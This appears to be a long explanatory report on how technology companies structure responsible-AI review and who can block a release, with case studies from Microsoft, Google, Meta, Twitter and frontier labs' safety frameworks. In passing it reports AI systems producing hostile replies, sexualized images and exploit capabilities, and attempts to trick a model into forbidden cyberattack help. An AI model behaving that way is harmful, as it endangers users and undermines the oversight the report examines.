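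A company may not need a new gate if product teams already have to pass one. A data scientist interviewed for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* wrote checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to the company's privacy impact assessment, a ten-question form that every product team had to complete before launch. The data scientist no longer had to persuade anyone to answer them. People from other teams also began to get in touch, wanting to work on fairness.

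A product manager in the same study also began by adding small things to the company's privacy practice, because people there already agreed that privacy was important. The product manager and the data scientist both eventually wanted a separate fairness assessment. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last unless senior leaders gave fairness more resources. The participants who described this approach all worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and a smaller company may have no established privacy review to build on.

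Adding questions gets answers from every product team, but someone still has to judge the answers, and a privacy reviewer may not know which ones are worrying. Privacy and fairness can also conflict. To learn whether the hiring tool ranks women lower, the company needs to know which applicants are women, but a privacy reviewer may prefer that it never collect this information.

### What a gate adds

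A gate's clearest advantage is that it reaches people who would never ask for help, like Siva, the director who saw no need for the fairness team. Audits were among the least common practices in the survey by Smith and colleagues, so requiring them could cover many more products than leaving them voluntary.

A gate may also make product teams look for problems themselves. One participant in the Ahlawat study called the responsible AI review "just another thing that teams have to go through", along with privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms in advance. This could be the gate's most valuable effect, since a team that finds a flaw early can fix it with less work. However, the evidence comes from people who work on responsible AI, who may not see whether product teams prepare by examining their products thoroughly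 or by learning what reviewers usually ask.

Some of these companies made review optional at first, and the staff spent their time "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Later, with support from company leaders, they made it compulsory. By then they had learned how to run it, and product teams had grown used to the idea.

Reviewers with formal authority are also in a safer position than advisers. Dave, who left his job because he expected to have to tell a product team to drop a launch, would have been objecting as an individual. A reviewer who refuses a product is doing her job, and a committee can refuse it under its own name. Even an engineer on the product team may find it easier to say "the reviewers will ask about this" than "I think this is wrong." Reviewers still take some risk, because they may later want a job in the group whose launch they blocked.

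### Late reviews and careful answers

Reviewers who see a product just before launch can stop it, but they may be too late to improve it much. Earlier chances to improve it often go unused. Most of the 16 designers in *PrivacyMotiv* (2025) regularly reviewed designs with colleagues, but none of the 16 had ever carried out a privacy review. Some at larger companies said their legal or ethics departments had little part in routine design reviews. Companies can avoid some of this delay by reviewing a product more than once. In the Ahlawat study, companies with the most developed procedures typically had several checkpoints, with named people responsible for approving each stage.

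A more serious weakness is that reviewers often rely on the product team's own account. Nahar and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested responsible AI assessment tools on volunteers, who are likely to be motivated already. These tools may draw much less thoughtful answers from a team that only wants to launch.

Under time pressure, a review can turn into box-ticking. Many practitioners in the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues feared this was happening to their own work. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, some companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, because yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking. Written descriptions make empty answers easier to spot, but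 somebody has to read them all.

Product teams can also learn which wording is likely to delay a launch. "The model marks down applicants who have been out of work for more than a year" would probably hold one up, while "Performance varies somewhat across applicant segments" might not, even though both sentences could describe the same chart. Some leaders suspected teams of cherry-picking data.

### How queues build up

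A compulsory review can also create a queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, submissions arrive at random and each takes a random time to review. If the reviewers can handle *c* submissions a week and *a* arrive, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(*c* − *a*) weeks. If they can handle ten a week, a decision takes half a week on average when eight arrive, one week when nine arrive, two weeks at 9.5 and ten weeks at 9.9. A review team that seems to be keeping up can therefore become very slow after a small rise in launches.

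Real reviewers would probably not let the queue grow that long. They would read faster, ask fewer questions or send more products through the quick review, so the company would miss more risks without anyone choosing to. *How Privacy-Savvy Are Large Language Models?* (2024) proposes using language models to do some of the work in pre-launch privacy reviews. This could shorten the queue. But a model that reads only the submission would, like a human reviewer, miss what the product team left out. It would help more if it could test the product.

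### Does a veto make product teams hide problems?

When reviewers can block a launch, product teams have a reason to keep quiet about flaws that they don't have when reviewers only advise. Suppose reviewers hold a launch for six weeks whenever they learn of a flaw like the career-break penalty, and would find it on their own one time in five. A product manager who reports the flaw just before launch loses six weeks, while one who says nothing loses an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 weeks.

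Better detection alone wouldn't make reporting a flaw faster than hiding it. Even if reviewers found every flaw, hiding one would delay the launch by six weeks, the same as reporting it. The company would also have to punish concealment. If reviewers had a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden flaw, the punishment would have to be as bad as a further 24 weeks of delay, because 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6. If they found three flaws in five, the equivalent of four further weeks would be enough.

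If the product manager had reported the flaw early in development, when a fix took one week, he would have lost less time than the 1.2 weeks he could expect to lose by hiding it. The same veto can therefore encourage people to report flaws at the start of a project but hide them at the end.

The example assumes that product managers care only about the schedule, which is unfair to many of them. It also assumes that the product manager knows about the flaw, but the data scientist may never have told him. There is little real-world evidence that product teams hide flaws to avoid a veto. Some participants in Google's voluntary workshops asked about being blocked, and a participant in the Ahlawat study reported secret release dates, but neither shows a team hiding a flaw for that reason. No study appears to have compared what product teams disclose to reviewers who can block a launch with what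 they disclose to advisers who can't.

### A veto that nobody uses

A company may report that its reviewers have a veto but have never refused a product. Perhaps product teams fix serious problems beforehand because they know the reviewers would otherwise refuse. Or perhaps the reviewers have learned that an executive would overrule them, and no longer try. Refusals are zero in both cases, but other records would differ.

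| Record | If the veto deters product teams | If the veto has no force |
|---|---|---|
| First submission compared with the launched product | Reviewers' questions often lead to changes | The two are nearly identical |
| Abandoned features and projects | Some teams give up risky ideas and cite the review | Nobody cites the review |
| Escalations | Executives usually back the reviewers | Executives usually back the product team, or reviewers have stopped escalating |
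| Conditions of approval | Product teams meet them on time | Deadlines pass without consequences |
| Launches without approval | Rare, and somebody investigates | Common, or nobody counts them |

Companies would have to keep these records as they go, because people will later disagree about why a team dropped a feature. Sahoo and colleagues call for researchers to document and analyze real veto decisions. That would be useful, but studying only refusals would miss the product teams that fixed their problems beforehand and the reviewers who had given up. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that institutions can treat a record of careful deliberation as a substitute for changing a decision, so the most informative entries would be those that show what changed in the product.

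Even good records could be misleading, because reviewers with plenty of authority might approve everything if they fail to recognize the risks. Few products would then change, and there would be nothing to escalate. Someone would have to test a sample of approved products independently to rule this out.

A veto's deterrent effect is hardest to see when it works before a product team submits anything. A company could look for it by comparing products on either side of the threshold for review. Suppose the company requires a review for any product with more than 100,000 expected users. Products with 90,000 and 110,000 expected users should carry similar risks, so if teams just above the threshold fix more problems before they submit, the review is probably the reason. The company should also check how many products fall just below the threshold. An unusually large number with 99,000 expected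 users would suggest that teams take the veto seriously enough to avoid it.

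## What happened at firms that changed their structure?

When a company moves its responsible AI staff, many of its products and managers stay the same, so if it starts to miss more risks, the new structure is an obvious possible cause. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Twitter all made such moves between 2022 and 2026. Journalists obtained internal memos and recordings from some of them, which reveal more about particular launches than anonymous interviews usually do. Much of this evidence comes from people who had just lost their team or their job, and the replies come from company spokespeople.

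### Microsoft

In 2022 Microsoft combined several arrangements. Its central Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules and reviewed sensitive uses, meaning those that could affect someone's legal position or life chances, injure them, or threaten human rights. The hiring tool would have counted as a sensitive use. Part-time champions in product and sales teams referred cases for review. These reviews sometimes changed products. Microsoft said that year that one review had led it to restrict who could use Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real person's speech.

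At Microsoft, a separate Ethics and Society team helped product teams apply the rules. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One former employee said colleagues read the central office's principles and didn't know how they applied. The team showed them, and wrote rules where none existed.

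In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others to other parts of the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed." An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", because more of its work would take place inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees.

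Microsoft said in its defense that it had spent six years adding responsible AI staff to its product teams and central office. This is plausible, given that the company said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. But these figures don't show how many of the transferred specialists still did ethics work, or whether they could object to a launch. Montgomery's explanation also suggests that Microsoft moved them at least partly to ship faster, and their new managers were under pressure to do so.

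The best-documented product is Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 the ethics team warned in a memo that users could type an artist's name and get images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns in the memo.

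The central team found the risk and wrote the memo before Microsoft eliminated the team, so embedding can't explain this outcome. The team had trouble getting somebody to act.

It is harder to tell whether a larger ethics team would have prevented the problems with Bing's chatbot. Microsoft launched it in February 2023, when the team was down to about seven people, and the chatbot soon produced hostile and disturbing replies in long conversations. Critics cited in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) thought more laboratory testing might have caught the problem. A larger team might have done that testing, but it might also have had no access to a secret project or no time before the launch.

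Shane Jones, a software engineering manager outside the product team, later found further problems in the image tool, by then called Copilot Designer. He tested it in his spare time and reported internally that harmless prompts could produce violent or sexualized pictures. Dissatisfied with the response, he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and spoke to CNBC in March 2024. Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts he had criticized. Jones was neither an embedded specialist nor a gatekeeper, and his evidence seems to have had more effect once it was public.

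The central review outlasted the ethics team, and staff who build systems for customers were still submitting cases to it in 2026. The company therefore still has a central office and local staff, but no longer has the team that was meant to connect them.

### Google

Google published its AI principles in 2018 and created a Responsible Innovation team that year to review projects against them. Other teams researched AI ethics. In February 2021, after the acrimonious departure of the researcher Timnit Gebru, Google put its responsible AI research teams under one executive, Marian Croak (Fortune, 2021).

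Two Google employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that the company's central ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, carried by Insurance Journal, 2023). The exceptions included research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Google was therefore using the consultancy model for most other products.

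OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put this arrangement under pressure. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms, according to a New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). In December, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. She said products still needed a perfect score on child safety, but perhaps only 80% or 85% on fairness.

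Employees then tested Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. One said that a pilot who followed its landing instructions would often have crashed. Another asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled them. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers.

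On either account, the reviewers could not hold the launch themselves, and their power was closer to a right to escalate than a veto. Lack of access was not the problem, and almost everyone involved must have known about the risk.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before, and says that all generative AI projects were reviewed. Testing also led the company to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human, so that users would not mistake it for a person. These are the company's own figures and examples, and they don't show how often reviewers delayed or refused a product.

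Early in 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team. *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, a Digital Watch summary, says that Gennai had left and about 90% of the team was moving to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. Employees wondered who would carry out the reviews. Google said the work would continue and that the move put the team at the center of its trust and safety efforts. The summary also says that most teams did not have to seek the reviewers' guidance. Google may have counted reviews that a wider launch process required, even where consulting this team was optional.

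Within days of Wired's story, Google launched a feature that generated pictures of people. Google soon paused it because it had produced historically absurd images, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The timing suggests that most of the development and review came before the split, so the split was probably not the cause. Google's update for 2023 describes a discussion of photorealistic images of people that weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses. If that discussion covered the new feature, the reviewers saw the product but concentrated on a different risk.

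In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the company would also move responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled." He said the changes would make accountability clearer and that Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) says some product areas had their own launch reviews.

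Google's February 2026 *Progress Report* describes the resulting system. A launch review forum at DeepMind approves new models. Products built on those models go through central expert reviews and their own forums. So Google has moved towards the gatekeeper model for launches, while placing many of its specialists near the people whose work they review.

Google partly reversed this placement later in the year. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that a responsibility team of 90 people would leave DeepMind for global affairs, which also handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganization to early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes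 the Journal's story, says members feared they would lose access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and so be unable to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. In 2024 it had wanted such staff closer to the models. Both arguments are reasonable, but the staff are worried about losing what they need to find unreported risks. The move changes who employs the testers but not necessarily who approves a launch, so Google could keep a strong launch gate and still have reviewers who know less about what they are reviewing.

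### Meta

Meta's responsible AI team, which dated from 2019, looked for problems such as training data that left out some groups. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy, that it had to negotiate at length with other departments over its projects, and that layoffs in 2023 had left little of it. Meta had closed a separate responsible innovation team of about two dozen people in 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2023 that some employees had circulated memos urging Meta to speed up its approval process for AI.

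In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up what remained of its responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI product group, and others would work on AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said Meta would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. The company had replaced a weak central team with embedded staff, which could have given those staff better access to its new products. No public evidence shows whether they got it, or what happened when they disagreed with their new managers.

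A second change affected gatekeeping at Meta, where risk assessors had to approve most product updates before they reached users. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Humans would no longer review every project by default, but a team could ask for a human review.

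Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that it would keep human experts for new and complex issues. The documents, however, showed that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, who had directed the responsible innovation team, told NPR that most engineers and product managers were not privacy experts and that their bosses did not mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

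There is a good argument for Meta's plan. If software handled 90% of cases and the number of reviewers stayed the same, they could give each remaining case up to ten times as much attention. An automated system also applies its rules consistently and has no queue. But it would rely on the product team's account and, like a human reviewer who did the same, would miss whatever the team left out. Audits would miss it too unless the auditors looked beyond the questionnaire.

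In October 2025, Meta laid off staff in its risk organization, including reviewers. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, attributed the layoffs to progress in automating reviews. Meta doesn't appear to have published how often its audits overturn automated decisions, which would be the most useful figure for judging the new system.

Meta's best-known failure in this period became public in August 2025, when Reuters published extracts from the company's internal rules for chatbots. The rules had explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. People whose job was to catch such dangers had approved them, including legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist, so the problem was not too little human review. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

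### Twitter

Twitter had a machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury from early 2021, that studied the company's algorithms and published its findings. The team worked with internal data but had no general power to block launches.

Its most famous project began with complaints from the public. In 2018 Twitter had introduced a tool that cropped photos for previews by predicting where people would look first. In September 2020, users posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and the preview often showed the white one. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before launch, but admitted it should have anticipated the possible harm.

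Three of its researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a larger test for *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined pictures of people from different groups and recorded which person the tool kept. Compared with equal treatment, the tool favored women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%. They found no evidence for some users' suspicion that it focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. Twitter began showing full images in its mobile apps, and Chowdhury concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture.

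Twitter's change to image cropping is one of the clearest published cases of an internal study supporting a product change. However, the tool had been in use for more than two years before users raised the alarm, so the study did not catch an unreported risk before launch. The fix was also easy, because Twitter could stop cropping most images.

The team later found problems that users had not demonstrated. In August 2021 it offered prizes to outsiders who could find other biases in the cropping tool, and the winner showed that the tool favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. A study published that October found that Twitter's ranked timeline amplified the political right more than the left in six of seven countries. The researchers could not say why, and no specific change to the timeline is known to have followed. Ranking was central to Twitter's business, so changing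 it would have been much harder than changing the cropping tool.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On November 4 the company laid off about half of its employees, including almost all of the ethics team. The stated reason was that Twitter was losing money. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, Twitter did not say it was moving the specialists into product groups.

The company, now called X, doesn't appear to have rebuilt the team. Musk's AI company xAI took over X in March 2025. In January 2026, Britain's media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X over reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. The old ethics team might have warned about this, but it had studied different systems under different owners, and a warning might not have changed the company's decision.

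### What was caught, and what was missed?

The documented cases can be sorted by the three steps needed to catch a risk.

| Case | Did safety staff or reviewers have access? | Did they recognize the risk? | What did the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator and living artists | Yes | Yes | Launched it; accounts differ on how much it changed |
| Bard's dangerous answers | Yes | Yes | Launched it as an experiment, with safeguards |
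| Google's pictures of people | Probably | Apparently not this risk | Launched the feature, then paused it |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes | They missed or accepted it | Removed the passages after a reporter asked |
| Twitter's cropping tool | Before launch, only the company's own testing is known | Only after users complained | Stopped most cropping on mobile |

In the first two cases, specialists found the risk and executives launched anyway. These cases are only limited evidence that companies mostly need to give reviewers more power, because news reports make overruled warnings look more common, relative to missed risks, than they are. Reviewers who object and lose have a memo and a reason to show it to a journalist, while a risk they never see leaves no memo to leak.

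None of the five cases shows that moving staff caused a company to catch or miss a risk. The Image Creator memo predates the end of Microsoft's ethics team, and Bard came out before Google split its reviewers. The loss is clearest at Twitter, where the people who had published studies of its algorithms were gone. Twitter's case shows what can happen when a company removes specialists, but it provides little evidence about whether they should work centrally or inside product teams.

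### Why cause is hard to establish

Microsoft and Meta cut staff as well as moving them. If an embedded group of ten misses more problems than a central group of 30 did, the reason could be its position in the company, its size or the loss of its most experienced people. Interviewees at other companies also said they lost contacts in reorganizations, so a move may do temporary harm even if the new structure is better.

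The products changed at the same time as the structures. Suppose a company launches 20 AI features in the year before a reorganization, and four cause public harm. The next year it launches 50, and ten cause harm. The number of failures more than doubles, but the rate stays at 20%. Even an unchanged rate is hard to interpret. A chatbot that can discuss anything is harder to test than a tool that crops photographs, so if the newer products were more like the chatbot, the new structure might have kept the rate from rising.

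A researcher would normally deal with this by comparing the company with a similar one that had not reorganized. None of these four is a good comparison, because all of them broke up, moved or cut a responsible AI team between September 2022 and April 2024, just as the generative AI race began. The race may have caused both the reorganizations and the hurried launches, so the two could appear together even if structure made no difference.

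Changes of leadership also make it harder to isolate the effect of structure. Musk changed Twitter's priorities as well as its staff. Google's 2026 move came within weeks of a change of leadership at DeepMind. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory and its founder, Demis Hassabis, moved to a role covering strategy and artificial general intelligence. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) adds that a major Gemini model was months late, several leading researchers had left for competitors, and some employees had resigned over a deal with the Pentagon. If Google's next model has a serious flaw, any of these events could help explain it, as could the new position of the 90 people.

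Still, that move may be more informative than the others, because the reports describe a transfer without layoffs. Google could record which models and test results the team sees before and after the move, how early it sees them, and which risks it raises first. With those records, Google could tell whether distance from the developers reduced what the team could find, without waiting for a public failure.

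## Who can stop a release at the frontier AI companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train models that many other companies build on. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch. The frameworks list the dangerous abilities a company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. They also set out who decides, so outsiders know more about the formal powers at these companies than at most companies in the interview studies. Outsiders know much less about how people use those powers.

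### OpenAI

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model before launch and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can ask for deeper tests, find the safeguards inadequate or recommend deployment.

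The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The arrangement is close to the consultancy model, except that the review is compulsory.

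The board has more power. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety and Security Committee of the board, announced in May 2024, that oversees major model releases. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors act, whereas a gatekeeper would have to approve a launch before it could go ahead.

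OpenAI's directors may be freer to object to a release than most directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points to a concession that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when OpenAI restructured. In safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board, partly to strengthen the committee's work.

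It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025, the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had halted or changed a release. He declined to say because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't apply any of the checks that would show whether its veto deters people or has no force.

The committee also depends on the people who gather the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the report was right, the advisers and directors might have less evidence, though nobody's formal powers would have changed.

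### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a named official a share in the release decision. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether to deploy it. The officer's duties included approving such decisions, so the officer could presumably hold up a launch the chief executive wanted. Before going ahead, the two had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. The board would hear about a risky launch in time to object, but the policy did not require its approval.

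In October 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. As a founder, he is difficult to ignore and knows the models well. But he also owns part of the company and helped lead the research that the post required him to check.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around regular risk reports. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had also dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The officer keeps the same formal powers but is weaker without that written rule to point to. In November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) still listed Responsible Scaling Officers among the senior people who decide whether to go ahead.

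Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the gatekeeper model on paper. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached a critical capability level could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The framework's examples of such bodies include the laboratory's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but it does not specify which council decides in a given case or who could overrule it. The launch review forum that Google described in February 2026 also approves new models. The 90 people Google moved out of DeepMind later that year presumably did some of the testing these reviewers rely on.

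| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | Staff, in two reports | Staff, in similar reports | Staff, in a safety case |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and sometimes outside ones | The framework doesn't specify |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A council or launch forum |
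| Who can overrule them? | The board | The board, which learns of the decision before launch | The framework doesn't specify |
| Closest model | Consultancy, with compulsory review and a board that can step in | Gatekeeper, with a senior executive as one of two people at the gate | Gatekeeper |

None of the three companies uses the embedded model to decide launches, though many of the people who write the reports probably work close to the researchers who train the AI models.

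### How binding are these rules?

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail an executive dedicated to risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar, and the rest, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

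These scores are based on documents and don't measure how a company behaves. The criteria were also demanding for a young industry. But the researchers calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying the best practices already found among its competitors, so a lack of known methods can't fully explain the shortfall.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. Under this test, control requires someone who can stop the system while stopping it can still change the outcome, and who has to answer for failing to do so. The ability to warn, audit or recommend doesn't count. The paper asks companies to publish four things: an identifiable person who owns each decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. It also asks companies that have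 never stopped anything to say so.

By this standard, OpenAI's framework does well at identifying who decides, which is the chief executive, but badly at reporting, because it doesn't commit the company to publishing how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this figure is more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant reviewers or careless developers.

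The paper supports its proposal with a list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota assembly line. These examples show that many institutions find it useful to have someone who can say no, but not that such a person would work in an AI company, and the paper concedes that every analogy breaks down somewhere. Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

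The European Union has gone further than asking for a name. Companies can use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security asks them to assign four kinds of responsibility for large-scale risks:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Senior executives own the risks, and they may be the same people who run research or product development.
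- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work without also running the business that creates the risks.
- An internal audit function, or something similar, checks that the whole process works.

The company also has to give these people enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. The third responsibility is the most relevant to unreported risks, because it puts someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch at the top of the company. But the code doesn't require that this person be able to block a launch.

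OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee large-scale risks for EU purposes. For deployment decisions, the document refers readers to the older framework, under which the chief executive makes the final decision. The section on responsibility names no independent risk executive and no head of audit. The document is a public summary, so a fuller version for regulators may name them.

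### The trial of GPT-4 in India

Before OpenAI had a framework, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, a major investor that was building OpenAI's models into its own products. In a statement for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said GPT-4 was the first deployment eligible for the board's review.

In June 2024 The New York Times published an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but it gave its approval later.

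Microsoft's admission confirms the central claim. Other parts rest on fewer sources. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider launch. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a book about OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman hadn't mentioned it during the meeting.

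The board's formal power made no difference because nobody submitted the test for review. The engineers who ran it may not have thought of a small trial in one country as a release, and the rule that counted it as one was new. The company that wanted the trial had everything it needed to start it. If Hagey's account is right, the directors learned about the trial only because someone with no formal role in the review spoke up.

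### Has a safety framework ever delayed a release?

The clearest case is Astra, a model OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026. On August 7, the company said its own tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development, test it more and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

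On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating. A model with this rating can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The company planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers at first.

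So a framework slowed a commercially important model and changed the product. Anthropic had taken a milder step in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons.

OpenAI has not said who was responsible for delaying Astra. The Safety Advisory Group may have insisted on a delay, or the chief executive may have wanted one regardless of its advice. The company was also dealing with a serious security incident that summer, which would have made any launch of a powerful hacking model hard to defend. The rules also didn't work quite as written. OpenAI's framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but two weeks before confirming Astra's rating, OpenAI was still describing changes to the framework as future work.

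Astra's risk was also the kind a framework catches best. OpenAI had listed cyberattacks as a danger, written down a threshold and built tests for it, so nobody on the development team had to raise the problem unprompted. The December 2025 evaluation found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Decision-makers would have to learn about a danger that isn't on the list in some other way.

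### Harm before the launch

A launch review can't stop harm that a model does before anyone proposes to launch it. This gap used to be minor, because a model that could only classify photographs or complete sentences did little until it had users. Companies now train models as agents that run programs, use the internet and work for hours without supervision, and their own staff get the strongest ones first. A company's researchers can leave a risk unreported, just as a product team can, but long before there is a product.

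In a hypothetical example, a company's models would cause ten serious incidents if nobody intervened, four during training, testing or internal use and six after launch. A launch review that prevents 90% of the incidents after launch would prevent 5.4 of the ten, and even a perfect review would prevent only six.

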